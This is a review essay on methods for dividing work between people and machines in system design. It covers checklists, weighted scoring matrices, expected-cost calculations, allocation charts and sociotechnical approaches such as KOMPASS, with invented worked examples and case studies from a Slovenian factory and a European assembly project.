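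Pulliam and colleagues were nevertheless confident that the procedure would improve control rooms. They reasoned that the industry had neglected allocation, so any systematic approach would be better than its current practice. Their conclusion is plausible but does not follow, because a procedure can take up a great deal of experts' time and still produce the allocation the designers would have chosen anyway.

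### Scoring the allocation

Pulliam and colleagues also tried to express the panel's judgments as a "goodness of allocation" score. For the core performance test, the panel rates how heavily a function draws on each of the eight kinds of activity, from 0 if the function does not use the activity to 5 if it takes the operator close to human limits. The panel leaves out the zeros and reverses the other ratings, so that 5 becomes 1 and 1 becomes 5. The average, converted to a percentage, is the score for that test. The panel scores the other tests in a similar way and averages the results for each function.

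An average can hide a serious problem. In an invented example, a function makes only light demands on seven activities, each rated 1, but takes the operator's memory close to its limit, rated 5. Reversing the ratings gives seven 5s and one 1, which average 4.5 out of 5. The function therefore scores 90% on core performance, even though an operator might fail at it whenever there is too much to remember.

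To account for safety, the panel multiplies each function's average by an estimate of how serious its failure would be. The plant's overall score is the average of the results. This method can give a higher score to a function that is more dangerous and worse allocated. Suppose a minor function scores 80% and has a weight of 1, while a critical function scores 40% and has a weight of 3. Their safety scores are 80 and 120, and the overall score is 100, even though neither allocation is perfect. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights would give a more sensible 50. Pulliam and colleagues also report unweighted averages for each function and each test, which are better for finding weak allocations.

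The overall score for Grand Tower is not a real measurement, because Pulliam and colleagues had no data for cost, crew organisation or job satisfaction. They entered arbitrary values for those three tests to demonstrate the calculation.

They warned that scores would be less reliable than written descriptions and a less dependable measure of whether an allocation was good. Before the trial, they guessed that trained raters' consistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect, would be 0.80 to 0.95 for descriptions and 0.65 to 0.85 for scores. They did not report measuring either. They recommended using the scores only to supplement written criticisms, because designers can see directly from a description what to correct.

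## How do checklists and scored criteria allocate functions?

Pulliam and colleagues' "goodness" score rates an allocation that a team has already proposed. In criteria-based methods, the team applies the criteria earlier, while it is still choosing an allocation.

Designers can use a list of criteria to filter out unacceptable options, score and rank the options, or start a discussion with the people who will do the work. Filtering and scoring can lead to opposite decisions. Designers using a safety filter would reject an option that fails it, however cheap, but in a ranking the option's low cost might make up for its poor safety.

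### Ruling options out

When NASA was planning a permanent space station, von Tiesenhausen complained in *An Approach Toward Function Allocation Between Humans and Machines* (1982) that designers had no systematic, widely used method for dividing work between astronauts and automatic systems. The report offered a set of checklists to use until someone developed something better.

Designers start with a list of the station's functions in two groups. The first group keeps the station running and includes power, communications and life support. Von Tiesenhausen considered this work unproductive and wanted people to do little of it. The second group includes experiments, construction and servicing satellites. This work was the reason for having a crew, so people were to play a major part in it. The designers then break each function into tasks and divide the sensing, interpreting, deciding and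 so on between the astronaut and the equipment. Several lists of criteria limit their choices.

| Filter | Examples of the criteria |
| --- | --- |
| People must take part | Nobody can reduce the work to preset procedures; someone has to pick signals out of noise or judge what an event means |
| Consider excluding people | The work needs unbroken attention for more than about 20 minutes, very large forces, or the detection of rare events |
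| Automation is technically feasible | Components exist or engineers can develop them in time; designers can predict how the system will fail and contain the effects |
| Automation is economically feasible | It costs less than using a person for the same result, and the project has the money |
| Automate completely | The law requires it, the surroundings would injure a person, or the work is beyond human speed or precision |

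The filters can contradict each other. Suppose a sensor's noisy readings contain a faint sign of a leak about once a year. Under one filter, a person must take part to pick the signal out of the noise, but under another, designers should consider excluding people because the event is rare. Von Tiesenhausen gives no rule for such cases. As on Price's matrix, the best answer is probably to redesign the function.

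Like the Fitts list, these filters go out of date. Von Tiesenhausen thought machines might soon take over at least three of the capabilities listed as unique to humans, so a team using such a list needs to know when someone last checked it.

Von Tiesenhausen suggests a twelve-column table for evaluating how well people would perform each function. Designers rate some factors, such as the technical risk of using a person and the extra cost, as low, medium or high. In other columns they note facts such as where the person would be and how often the work comes up. In the last column they recommend a person, a machine or both. No formula derives this recommendation from the other eleven columns. It depends on the designers' judgment, so two designers could enter identical ratings and recommend different methods.

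The report also lists 32 short guidelines, which leave a lot to judgment as well. Under them, designers should consider automating both routine tasks and tasks that astronauts seldom perform, which together cover a large part of anyone's work. Designers should also avoid unnecessary automation and the loss of manual skills.

The procedure in Usability BoK, based on work by Sujan and Pasquini in 1998, combines a filter with a later evaluation. As in Pulliam and colleagues' procedure, designers first assign the functions that must go to people or to machines. They allocate the rest provisionally, and some of these can move between person and machine during operation, for example when the operator's workload rises. The designers then group the human tasks into jobs and evaluate both the jobs and the allocation on criteria that include safety, cost, job satisfaction and the effect on society.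 Evaluating whole jobs could reveal that tasks acceptable on their own make a bad job when combined. The designers revise whatever does badly.

### Scoring the options

Filters often leave more than one acceptable option. *HFE Technology for Navy Weapon System Acquisition* (Baker, Johnson and colleagues, 1979), a survey of more than 70 human factors methods for the US Navy, describes an "evaluation matrix" taken from a 1976 work by Geer. To use the matrix, designers need an analysis of the system's functions, the performance each function requires, and information about similar systems. They choose and weight criteria such as cost, response time, error rate, reliability and survivability, then score how well the human and machine options meet each one.

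They also describe a simpler tool, a long list descended from the Fitts list, with one column of human characteristics and one of machine characteristics. It describes machines as expendable, for example, and people as "interested in personal survival". The analyst compares the function with both columns and decides "more or less subjectively" which suits it better, whereas scoring at least makes the analyst state how much each consideration counts.

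Designers usually combine weights and scores in a weighted sum, multiplying each score by the weight of its criterion and adding up the results. Suppose an office is deciding whether a clerk or a program should check incoming invoices. The managers score both options from 0 to 10, where a high score for cost means the option is cheap. They score job quality by the work the clerk would have under each option.

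| Criterion | Clerk checks | Program checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 6 | 9 |
| Cost | 4 | 8 |
| Job quality | 9 | 3 |

The finance manager gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, cost 0.3 and job quality 0.2:

- Clerk: (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 9) = 6.0
- Program: (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 3) = 7.5

The personnel manager accepts every score in the table but prefers weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5:

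- Clerk: (0.3 × 6) + (0.2 × 4) + (0.5 × 9) = 7.1
- Program: (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 8) + (0.5 × 3) = 5.8

The program wins with the finance manager's weights and the clerk wins with the personnel manager's, although the two managers agree about what the clerk and the program can do. The choice depends on how much job quality is worth compared with accuracy and money. If accuracy and cost keep the finance manager's ratio of 5 to 3, the clerk wins when job quality gets more than 36% of the weight. Measuring accuracy more carefully might not change the result. If a trial showed that the clerk deserved an 8 for accuracy instead of a 6, the program would still win with the finance manager's weights, by 7.5 to 7.0.

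The result also depends on which options the managers include. Suppose the program checks ordinary invoices and passes unusual ones to the clerk, and the managers score this arrangement 8 for accuracy, 6 for cost and 8 for job quality. It gets 7.4 with the finance manager's weights, almost as much as the program alone, and 7.6 with the personnel manager's, which is the highest total of all. Both managers might accept it without agreeing on the weights, but only if someone included it in the table.

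Overlapping criteria can have the same effect as a weight. Baker and colleagues' examples include both error rate and reliability, so a machine that seldom makes mistakes could get credit twice for much the same strength. Cost can also mislead, because a machine's purchase price is easy to see, while the cost of using people is spread over many budgets. Von Tiesenhausen counts selection, training, staff turnover, management, manuals and life support, and warns that designers may not notice some of these costs until the system is running. *MIL-STD-46855A* (Department of Defense, 2011) requires designers of US military systems to include the costs of selecting and training personnel when they compare options.

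Like an average, a weighted sum can hide a serious weakness. With the finance manager's weights, the program would still outscore the clerk by 6.9 to 6.0 even if it left the clerk with a job that scored 0 for quality. Managers who think that nobody should have such a job need a filter to rule it out, as well as a score. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-46855 Revision A* (1999) includes both kinds of tool, with a worksheet for screening allocations and a sample matrix for evaluating designs.

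### Expected value

For some functions, designers can replace scores out of ten with probabilities and costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, apply this idea to detecting failures. A detector can make two mistakes, which are to miss a real failure or to raise a false alarm. The designer works out how much these mistakes would cost on average with a person and with a machine. If correct decisions are worth the same either way, a simplified version of the calculation is:

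Expected cost = (*p* × *m* × *M*) + ((1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*)

Here *p* is the probability that a failure is present, *m* is the probability of missing it, and *M* is the cost of a miss. The probability of a false alarm when there is no failure is *f*, and *F* is its cost. The designer chooses whichever detector has the lower expected cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman's full method also includes the benefits of correct decisions.

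Suppose an inspector misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while an automatic detector misses only 5% but raises false alarms in 5%. A miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. (These figures are also invented.)

| How often a failure is present | Inspector's expected cost | Detector's expected cost | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 check in 100 | 0.21 | 0.10 | Detector |
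| 1 check in 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.055 | Inspector |

When failures are rarer, the detector has fewer to catch, and its false alarms outweigh the misses it prevents. The error rates of the inspector and the detector have not changed, so a designer who knew only those rates could not tell which to choose.

To use this method, the designer has to know both error rates for both detectors, the harms and benefits of the possible outcomes, and how common failures are. The frequency of dangerous failures is especially hard to estimate because they seldom happen. After 100 checks without a failure, either of the rates in the table would still be plausible. The formula also contains a value judgment, because someone has to set *M* and *F* by deciding how much weight to give an injury or a day without power.

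Baker and colleagues describe a similar calculation for a whole military system. Designers multiply the probability of each kind of mission by the system's reliability on that mission, and look for the allocation that gives the highest total. They consider only allocations that meet set limits on cost, reliability, readiness and the number and skills of personnel, so the method combines filters with a score. It also takes maintenance into account, so designers can compare the skilled operators an automatic system may save with the skilled repairs it may add.

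In the Navy's figures, human reliability at a task depends heavily on who does it. For repairing electronics, electronics technicians had a performance index of 0.99 and radarmen 0.30. The index was meant to be the proportion of observed performances that were effective, but the underlying data came from the judgments of experienced personnel. To estimate reliability on a job with several steps, designers multiply the indexes. Electronics technicians score 0.90 for analysing circuits, so their estimated reliability for analysis followed by repair is about 0.89. For electrician's mates, who score 0.63 and 0.78 on those steps, it is about 0.49. Multiplying the indexes assumes that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next.

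The most elaborate method in Baker and colleagues' survey was a computer program called the Functional Allocation Model, part of a larger set of design programs. It simulated a mission task by task. Operators changed their pace when they had a lot left to do and little time, and this changed their reliability. The program combined their reliability with that of the equipment to estimate the mission's chance of success. It also reported how many tasks the crew completed and how often they had to do two things at once, so it could detect an overloaded operator. But it needed more than two dozen kinds of input. Baker and colleagues note that designers who used it early in a project, when changing an allocation is cheapest, had to make major assumptions, particularly about equipment reliability.

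### Are the numbers too precise?

A total score such as 7.5 looks like a measurement even when the scores behind it are guesses. Beevis and Essens (1997), in *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation*, report that a NATO study group reviewed allocation techniques between 1988 and 1991 and found that most used only ordinal measurement, which ranks things without showing how far apart they are. The group could therefore relate few of the analyses directly to how well a system would perform.

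When ordinal ratings are added up, the result can depend on which numbers stand for the ratings. Suppose one option rates high on safety and low on affordability, another rates medium on both, and the two criteria have equal weight. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the options tie at 4. If they count as 1, 2 and 5, the first option wins by 6 to 4. If they count as 1, 3 and 4, it loses by 5 to 6. All three sets of numbers fit the ratings equally well, because ordinal ratings give only an order.

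The objection is correct if the designers treat the total as a measurement, but explicit weights also show people what they disagree about. Without the table, the two managers in the invoice example might argue about how accurate the program is, since accuracy sounds like a more respectable reason than the clerk's job. The table lets them see that they agree about accuracy and disagree about how much job quality should count. They can also try other weights. The lack of precision does no harm if the same option wins with every set of weights that anyone involved would defend, but if the winner keeps changing, the scores cannot settle the question.

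This defence works only if the team sets the weights before it sees the totals and keeps a record of them. Otherwise, a manager who wants the program can adjust the weights until the program scores highest, and the table will make the decision look more objective than it was. And if the clerk has no part in setting the weights, the numbers will not reflect the clerk's disagreement.

### Charts for discussion

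Task allocation charts, which Ip and colleagues assessed in 1990, involve users and don't use scores. According to the *Task Allocation* entry in the User-Centred Requirements Handbook, analysts need a good understanding of people's existing jobs and some idea of the new system. They pick out the tasks that could be divided in more than one way and draw a flow diagram of how people and computers share each one now. They then draw at least two charts of how the new system might divide each task, with notes on efficiency and job satisfaction. The users choose the chart they find most acceptable, or the analysts draw new ones.

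The handbook's example is a bank machine that develops a fault.

| | Machine calls the engineer | Staff call the engineer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Reports mechanical faults to the engineer; displays a signal if cash or receipt paper runs out | Displays an error warning |
| Bank staff | Refill the cash or paper | Check the cash and paper, refill them if necessary, and otherwise call the engineer |
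| Engineer | Rings the bank to arrange a visit | Answers the call and agrees a time |
| Advantage | The engineer hears about the fault at once | Staff have control of the process |
| Disadvantage | Staff cannot investigate first and may feel controlled by the engineer, who may feel controlled by the machine | Staff may not see the warning quickly, so the machine may be out of service for some time |

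A designer who compared only speed would let the machine make the call. The notes on the chart give reasons why the staff and the engineer might both dislike that arrangement. Scores can rank the options already in a table, but people discussing the chart may also think of a better one, such as having the machine alert the staff first and call the engineer only if nobody responds within ten minutes.

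The charts have no rule for when the staff prefer one arrangement and the engineer prefers the other. The example also has no column for the bank's customers, who are left without cash when nobody notices a warning. The analysts' choice of columns can therefore affect the result much as a choice of weights does, and it may be harder to spot.

The handbook recommends rough drawings because the charts are meant to start discussion. Even so, *Methods to Support Human-Centred Design* (Maguire, 2001) estimates that the method takes ten days, with a minimum of five, compared with four days for making and testing a paper prototype of a screen. Maguire, who had worked on the 1990 assessment, also describes a way to try out an allocation once users have chosen it. Over about eight days, designers set up an imitation workplace and have future users act out the new process from scripts. In the bank's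 case, the designers could watch whether busy staff noticed the warning.

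## What do KOMPASS and other sociotechnical methods change?

Designers who use a matrix or a scoring table start with functions and find out afterwards what jobs they have created. With a sociotechnical method, designers plan the machines, the jobs and the organisation of work together, and divide functions between people and machines as part of that plan. This gives them more to adjust if, for example, an automated machine keeps stopping. They can change the machine, teach the operators to repair it, let the operators decide when to stop it, or pay them for the output of the whole line.

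### Joint optimisation

Sociotechnical design began in British coal mines, where researchers from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London investigated why productivity had fallen after the mines introduced new machinery. Grote, Waefler and colleagues summarise the findings in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*. Under the old system, miners worked in small groups that ran themselves, and each miner could do several jobs. Their pay depended on all the coal that three shifts hauled from their part of the seam. The new machinery brought larger shift groups of specialists, a deputy to coordinate them and separate pay for each task. When trouble in one task affected another, the specialists had neither the skills nor much reason to resolve it among themselves. The researchers considered this the main cause of the fall in productivity.

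They drew the principle of joint optimisation from the mines. Designers should look for the combination of technology and organisation that works best, instead of choosing the best machinery and then fitting people around it. Every workplace has breakdowns and changes in demand, so Grote and colleagues treat competent handling of such uncertainty as the main sign of a successful design.

Suppose a factory can buy a fast production line that makes 100 parts an hour or a slower one that makes 90. Operators can repair most faults on the slower line, but on the fast one they have to wait for a technician. In a ten-hour day, the fast line is stopped for three hours and makes 700 parts, while the slower line is stopped for one hour and makes 810. If the factory also trained the operators to repair the fast line, its stoppages might fall to an hour and a half, and it would make 850. The fast line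 is the better choice only if the factory also changes the operators' job, but an engineer who compared only the machines would choose it either way.

Critics complained that designers applying the principle tended to recommend self-regulating teams whatever the problem, which left workers little to decide when they were supposedly taking part in the design. They also complained that designers tended to accept technology somebody had already chosen and fit the organisation to it, which is not joint optimisation. Grote and colleagues trace this second habit partly to theory. In 1967 the sociologist Charles Perrow treated technology as the cause of an organisation's structure. By 1983 he thought this work had been one-sided, because managers' interests and an organisation's structure also shape the equipment it uses.

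### Why not decide function by function?

Grote and colleagues reject the three simple rules that Inagaki described, which are to automate whatever is cheaper to automate, whatever can be automated, or whatever machines do better. They object mainly that nobody using these rules sets out to design a worthwhile job. Under the first two rules, the operator's job is a by-product of the engineers' decisions.

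They also borrow an argument from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge against comparing people with machines. When designers automate a process because people cannot control it well enough, they usually leave a person to supervise the machine. But a person too slow to control the process is also too slow to check, moment by moment, whether the machine is controlling it properly, so even a correct comparison can still lead designers to create a job that nobody can do.

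The argument applies only to real-time supervision. An operator who cannot close a valve within half a second can still inspect it afterwards, or notice over several weeks that it is closing more slowly. Designers can therefore automate the valve and keep a useful role for the operator, as long as they specify what the operator should check and how long the check can take.

Like Jordan, Grote and colleagues regard people and machines as complementary. They think people are better at solving ill-defined problems and machines are more efficient at well-defined ones. This division is close to the Fitts list and can go out of date in the same way. Their more durable point is that people need the right conditions to use their strengths. An operator can diagnose an unfamiliar fault only with the necessary knowledge and the motivation to use it, and both depend on the operator's routine work. A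 designer who relies on people for emergencies therefore has to design their routine work to maintain both.

Pulliam and colleagues had recognised part of this when they required cognitive support, but they considered job satisfaction only after the team had proposed an allocation. In a sociotechnical method, job quality is one of the reasons for choosing an allocation.

### The three levels of KOMPASS

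Psychologists at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich developed KOMPASS for automated production. Its name comes from the German for "complementary analysis and design of production tasks in sociotechnical systems". Analysts use it to examine three levels: the work system (such as a production department), each person's job, and the interaction between people and machines. Grote and colleagues list 18 criteria, 14 of them for the first two levels.

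| Level | Criterion | What analysts look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work system | Task completeness | The department carries out a whole piece of work |
| Work system | Independence | It can absorb fluctuations and disturbances |
| Work system | Fit between regulation requirements and opportunities | People who must deal with a disturbance have the means to do so |
| Work system | Polyvalence | Workers can do one another's jobs |
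| Work system | Autonomy of work groups | Groups make joint decisions about their work |
| Work system | Boundary regulation by superiors | Supervisors manage the conditions around the group |
| Individual job | Task completeness | The same person plans, does and checks the work |
| Individual job | Planning and decision-making | The job requires thought |
| Individual job | Communication | The job requires cooperation with others |
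| Individual job | Learning and personal development | Workers can gain skills |
| Individual job | Variety | The work makes different kinds of demands |
| Individual job | Transparency of work flow | Workers can see how the work proceeds |
| Individual job | Influence over working conditions | Workers have a say in them |
| Individual job | Temporal flexibility | Workers have some choice about time |

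The aim at the level of the work system is to let people deal with a disturbance where it starts, before it spreads, which is a lesson from the coal mines. The criteria for individual jobs come mainly from action theory, a branch of psychology concerned with how people plan and regulate what they do. According to this theory, people become more competent and better motivated when they do complete tasks, which involve preparing, carrying out and checking the work, and require both hard thinking and routine.

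### The four criteria for people and machines

The remaining four criteria concern whether people can control the automation, which requires them to understand, predict and influence the process. In an invented example, one operator looks after a production cell. A robot loads metal castings into a milling machine, which cuts one every 40 seconds, and a camera measures the finished parts.

Process transparency means that the operator gets enough feedback to understand what the process and the machine are doing and to anticipate what will happen. A lamp that turns red when the cell stops is poor feedback, because it gives no warning and no reason. A screen that plots the width of each finished part is better, since the parts get wider as the cutting tool wears. If they gain 0.01 millimetres every 50 parts and are 0.03 millimetres from the limit, the operator can work out that the tool will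 last another 150 parts, or 100 minutes.

Dynamic coupling is the operator's freedom to choose when, where, how and with how much attention to carry out each step. An operator who has to hand the robot a casting every 40 seconds has almost none. If the robot had a rack that held 45 castings, the operator could fill it and do something else for half an hour. The coupling is dynamic because the operator can also choose to work more closely with the machine, for example by loading castings by hand while trying out a new product. A cell that never needed the operator would not meet the criterion, because the operator would have no steps to make choices about.

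Decision authority is the division of control between the person and the machine. *Human-Centred Collaborative System Supporting JIT Delivery in Manufacturing* (Černetič and Blatnik, 2005) assesses control over information separately from control over the work, which gives its version of KOMPASS five criteria at this level. If the cell's software rejects a part and displays only the word "fault", the operator controls neither. An operator with more authority could call up the measurements, accept the part or postpone a tool change. But giving people more authority is not always an improvement. For example, the robot should stop without waiting for approval when somebody opens the safety gate.

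Flexibility means that people can change the allocation during the work. The operator might let the robot load ordinary castings but take over for an awkward batch. Decision authority determines whether the operator may overrule one of the camera's measurements, while flexibility determines whether the operator may switch the camera off and measure the parts by hand. Tausch and Kluge (2023), in *Teaming mit Robotern*, recommend similar flexibility for collaborative robots, which work beside people without a cage. They describe a worker who makes a whole product and decides which steps to give to the robot.

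Even a cell that met all four criteria could fail because of something outside it. The operator may be allowed to postpone a tool change but not trained to judge when that is safe, which is a fault in the individual job. Or a supervisor may reprimand anyone who stops the cell, which discourages operators from using the authority they formally have. A designer who looked only at the machine would miss both problems, and new software would not fix them.

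### From analysis to discussion

A KOMPASS project has four phases. The company organises the project, experts analyse the existing work systems, the design team examines its own approach to the new system, and the team then derives requirements for the design.

For each criterion, analysts need to question workers who may never have heard of terms such as process transparency. Černetič and Blatnik found that showing workers a translation of the German materials was not enough, so they wrote an extended questionnaire with about two pages for each criterion. The complete questionnaire, covering 19 criteria, would run to nearly 40 pages. The sheet for dynamic coupling opens with a question about whether workers can choose the time, place, procedure and degree of attention for their work. It then gives the aim of the criterion, a short explanation, more detailed questions, guidance on rating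 the answers, space for the evaluator to justify the rating, and advice on design.

The later phases depend on discussion within a multidisciplinary team. A facilitator helps the members pool their knowledge and state assumptions they might otherwise leave unspoken. In the milling cell, an engineer might want to automate loading completely because operators sometimes put castings in crooked. An operator might reply that operators notice cracks while loading. The team could then agree on a requirement, such as "the operator must be able to inspect each casting before the machine clamps it", and leave the engineers to work out how to meet it. If the team had only rated how well people and machines load castings, the cracks might never have come up, because nobody had listed inspection as part of loading.

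Grote and colleagues want the facilitator to handle the method's values carefully, since experts who press their assumptions on a group can disrupt the discussion and provoke strong resistance. They acknowledge that the criteria rest on a view of people as capable of self-determination and development, and lead to designs with a lot of autonomy. A job with a fixed routine and few decisions would score badly even if the operator preferred it. Workers help decide how to meet the criteria but have much less say in whether they are the right ones.

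KOMPASS also gives designers more help within each task than at the boundaries between tasks. Grote and colleagues therefore combined it with Integral Organizational Renewal, a Dutch sociotechnical method. Designers using the Dutch method first divide production into flows. A furniture company, for example, could make tables and chairs in one flow or in two independent ones. They then assign control from the bottom up, giving each team every decision it can handle and passing only the rest to higher levels. They redesign the information systems and the process technology last. This order nearly reverses that of Pulliam and colleagues, in which the equipment came first. It gives the organisation more influence over the technology, but it is hard to follow in a factory that has already bought its machines.

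### KOMPASS in use

Černetič and Blatnik describe how KOMPASS was used to assess an existing system, the e-Dobave software at Iskraemeco, a Slovenian maker of electricity meters with over 2,000 employees. The company kept only a small stock of components beside the production line, and e-Dobave coordinated just-in-time delivery, in which components arrive almost exactly when workers need them. The software handled around 90 delivery requests a day, covering about 360 components from 35 outside suppliers and eight internal ones. KOMPASS was meant for automated production, and Černetič and Blatnik wanted to know whether it would also work for a system whose main purpose was to help people coordinate.

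The evaluation took more than a year and involved four researchers from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. They studied the platform on which the software ran, used the real software to play a "component delivery game" in their laboratory, visited the factory and met the staff who developed and maintained the system. They then assessed the criteria in a long interview with those staff. For each criterion, the evaluators chose a weight of 0, 1 or 2 for importance and a rating from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and multiplied the two.

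The scores average about 3.8 for the work system, 4.4 for individual jobs and 3.0 for the division of functions between people and machines. Flexible function allocation scored only 2. Černetič and Blatnik concluded that the company had the most to gain from making the allocation more flexible.

Multiplying importance by quality makes the scores hard to interpret. A score of 4 could mean that an important feature was very good (1 × 4) or that a very important feature was barely acceptable (2 × 2), and a company should respond quite differently to each. A feature of no importance would score 0 and look like the worst. The high average for individual jobs depends on a single criterion, communication and collaboration, which scored 8 because it was both very important and very good. With a weight of 1 it would have scored 4, and the average would have fallen to about 3.9, almost the same as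 for the work system.

The evaluators could have identified what most needs improvement by multiplying each feature's weight by its rating's distance from a perfect 5. The important, very good feature would score 1 × (5 − 4) = 1, and the very important, barely acceptable one would score 2 × (5 − 2) = 6.

The finding about flexibility holds despite this criticism, because a score of 2 can only mean "important and acceptable" or "very important and bad". But two other criteria also scored 2: the fit between the need for control and the means of control, and the amount of thinking and planning in people's jobs. The company might have gained as much from changing those.

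A more serious weakness is that developers and maintenance staff provided the final assessment, even of the variety and learning in other people's jobs. The production workers who requested components might have answered differently. Černetič and Blatnik concluded that the extended method suited collaborative systems, but they report no redesign at Iskraemeco. The case therefore shows that analysts could apply the criteria and obtain suggestions, but not whether the suggestions improved deliveries or anyone's work.

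A European research project called PSIM used KOMPASS to help companies change existing assembly work. *The E/S tool* (Jongkind, Little and colleagues, 2002) describes the project's software. Operators, supervisors, managers and engineers worked through eight steps with a facilitator. They set objectives, described their department, learned the theory, applied the KOMPASS criteria and linked each criterion to the objectives it affected. Then they proposed a solution, adapted it to their department and estimated how much it would change each criterion, and the software displayed the likely effects on their objectives. For example, a team that had linked polyvalence to faster delivery could see that training workers in one another's jobs should help.

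The project chose criteria for the prototype to meet its industrial partners' requirements. It kept four criteria for the work system and four for individual jobs, but none of the four for people and machines. The only ready-made solution in the software was the self-managed team. Users could therefore reorganise the people around an assembly line without any help from KOMPASS on what to automate. The project had reintroduced both faults that critics found in earlier sociotechnical design, which Grote and colleagues had meant the method to avoid.

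Jongkind and colleagues report that users and developers considered the test a success. They had designed the tool to need little expert support, but they found that the facilitator was very important. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, records that people in three assembly departments discovered more than 20 possible improvements. That count covers the whole PSIM approach, which also had tools for assessing things like lifting and posture, and it does not separate improvements the companies made from those they only identified.

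The best time to influence technology is before it is built. In 1995 Grote, Weik, Wäfler and Zölch wrote about using the criteria in simultaneous engineering, where a company develops a product and the means of producing it at the same time. A team in that position could still ask for a different control panel or a slower robot, whereas at Iskraemeco the software was already running.

### The Sheffield methods

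Psychologists at the University of Sheffield developed similar methods. In *Allocating Functions in Computer Integrated Manufacturing* (1989), Clegg and colleagues reviewed existing methods and proposed a new one for factories that use computers to link design, planning and production. After Older and colleagues compared published methods with the practice of naval designers, Waterson, Older Gray and Clegg followed the 1989 method with *A Sociotechnical Method for Designing Work Systems* (2002).

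In the 2002 method, designers and users first decide how to organise the work system as a whole. They then divide tasks among people before dividing them between people and machines. At each stage they consider criteria that cover jobs and the organisation as well as technology.

The order affects the result. Suppose three operators on a ship have to detect, identify and track aircraft. If each operator performs one step for the whole sky, automating detection eliminates one operator's job. If each performs all three steps for a third of the sky, automating detection removes part of everyone's job, and all three still deal with the aircraft from start to finish. The machine does the same thing in both cases, so a designer who considered only detection could not tell them apart.

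Waterson, Older Gray and Clegg tried the method in a workshop on redesigning part of a naval command and control system, and asked the participants for their views. Unlike the assessment at Iskraemeco, this was a design exercise. The participants' views are reasonable evidence of whether people could follow the method and found it useful. Testing whether it produced a better allocation would have required building or at least simulating the redesigned system, and comparing it with one designed in the usual way.

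Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd (2013), in *Function allocation in complex systems*, shift attention from the details of the method to its place in a project. They want function allocation to be an explicit stage early in development, with decisions that everyone can see. End users should take part, along with the people who commission and pay for the system. Participants should base their decisions on evidence, discuss them in terms of risk and revise them repeatedly, for example by planning for different scenarios. Talking about risk may help because project sponsors already do it. For example, a manager who isn't persuaded by an appeal to "process transparency" may still listen to a warning that nobody will notice a worn tool until the factory has made 500 faulty parts.

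McKay, Davis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Designing Socio-Technical Systems* that designers often allocate functions early without realising it. They explain that designers may rely on their own preconceptions, including the belief that technology is the answer to any problem, and leave users with fewer options later. Pulliam and colleagues had made much the same complaint about engineers.

McKay and colleagues use an imaginary restaurant to illustrate the wider consequences of an allocation. Its waiters write orders on paper, and its owners are considering letting customers order and pay through a tablet at the table. McKay and colleagues compare two versions of the whole restaurant, rather than the speed and accuracy of waiters and tablets at taking orders.

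| | Waiters take orders | Customers order on tablets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Specialists in separate teams | Fewer people, each trained in several roles |
| Food | Cooks prepare pizzas to order | A central kitchen prepares them and the restaurant heats them |
| Tips | Waiters keep a fixed share of their own and pass on the rest | All staff receive equal shares |
| Likely weakness | Nobody can cover for an absent specialist | A technical failure disrupts the service |

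Not all these changes follow from the tablets. The owners could introduce tablets and still make fresh pizzas, so the table compares two packages and cannot show which part of a package causes which effect. It does include consequences that a comparison of order-taking alone would miss. For example, sharing tips equally might encourage some staff to let others do the work. The restaurant is fictitious, so these are untested predictions by McKay and colleagues.

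Deciding early conflicts somewhat with another sociotechnical principle McKay and colleagues endorse, that designers should specify no more than they have to and let the people in the system work out the rest. If the restaurant's designers settle every task a year before opening, they leave the staff nothing to work out, but without any early decisions, the division of work will depend on the tablet supplier's standard product. A sensible compromise is to decide early which choices must stay open. The designers could require tablets that staff can also use to enter orders, and leave each restaurant to decide how many customers should order for themselves.

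### Time, access and authority

Covering this wider scope takes time. A routine assessment would probably take less than the year spent at Iskraemeco, where the researchers were also learning the software and adapting the method. A recent German successor gives a better idea of what companies will accept. *Towards Holistic Work System Design* (Hall, Schumacher and Bauernhansl, 2024) describes a prototype with 126 criteria covering people, technology and organisation. Analysts used it for six assessments of existing work systems at a construction and interior fitting company with about 7,500 employees. They collected data from interviews, documents and inspections, recorded it on paper and in spreadsheets, and worked out recommendations by hand.

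After this experience, Hall and colleagues set a limit of about 100 criteria and 150 minutes of data collection for each work system, so that analysts could cover several systems a day. That leaves about a minute and a half per criterion. In that time, an analyst can record whether operators have a say in their schedules, but can hardly find out whether they understand an automatic controller well enough to take over from it. Hall and colleagues accept this loss of depth and intend the method as a starting point for closer study. They also warn that a total score means little except in comparison with similar work systems.

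Analysts also need access to the workplace, because they have to watch the work and question the people who do it. An employer may not want outsiders asking whether jobs are interesting or whether supervisors interfere. At a new plant there is no work to watch, so analysts have to study a similar plant and judge which of its problems will carry over. At Iskraemeco, the researchers had access to the factory but still relied on technical staff for the final ratings.

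Design teams find authority harder to obtain than time or access, because the proposals often concern matters outside their control. An engineer can add a display to the milling cell, but training the operator to repair the machine may need money from another department, and letting the operator stop production takes a decision away from the supervisor. PSIM's industrial partners influenced which criteria went into the software, and no team using it could have restored the omitted criteria about machines. In the coal mines, a design team could have recommended paying miners for the output of all three shifts, but only management could have changed their pay. These limits support Challenger, Clegg and Shepherd's view that the people who commission and pay for a system should take part in the allocation.

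## Were the methods used in real design, and did they help?

Few researchers have questioned designers or gone through project records to find out whether designers used function allocation methods in their work, and most of those who did looked at military systems. These checks are necessary because designers can read about a method, learn it on a course or try it in a workshop without using it to design anything.

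### A search that found no cases

Between 1979 and 1981, the US Defense Department paid for a study by BioTechnology, the consulting firm in Virginia where Price and Pulliam worked. The firm's researchers examined published research and the histories of recent military procurements. Regulations required designers to allocate functions when designing each system, but Price and Pulliam wrote, "we could not find a single case" in which designers had done this systematically across a whole system.

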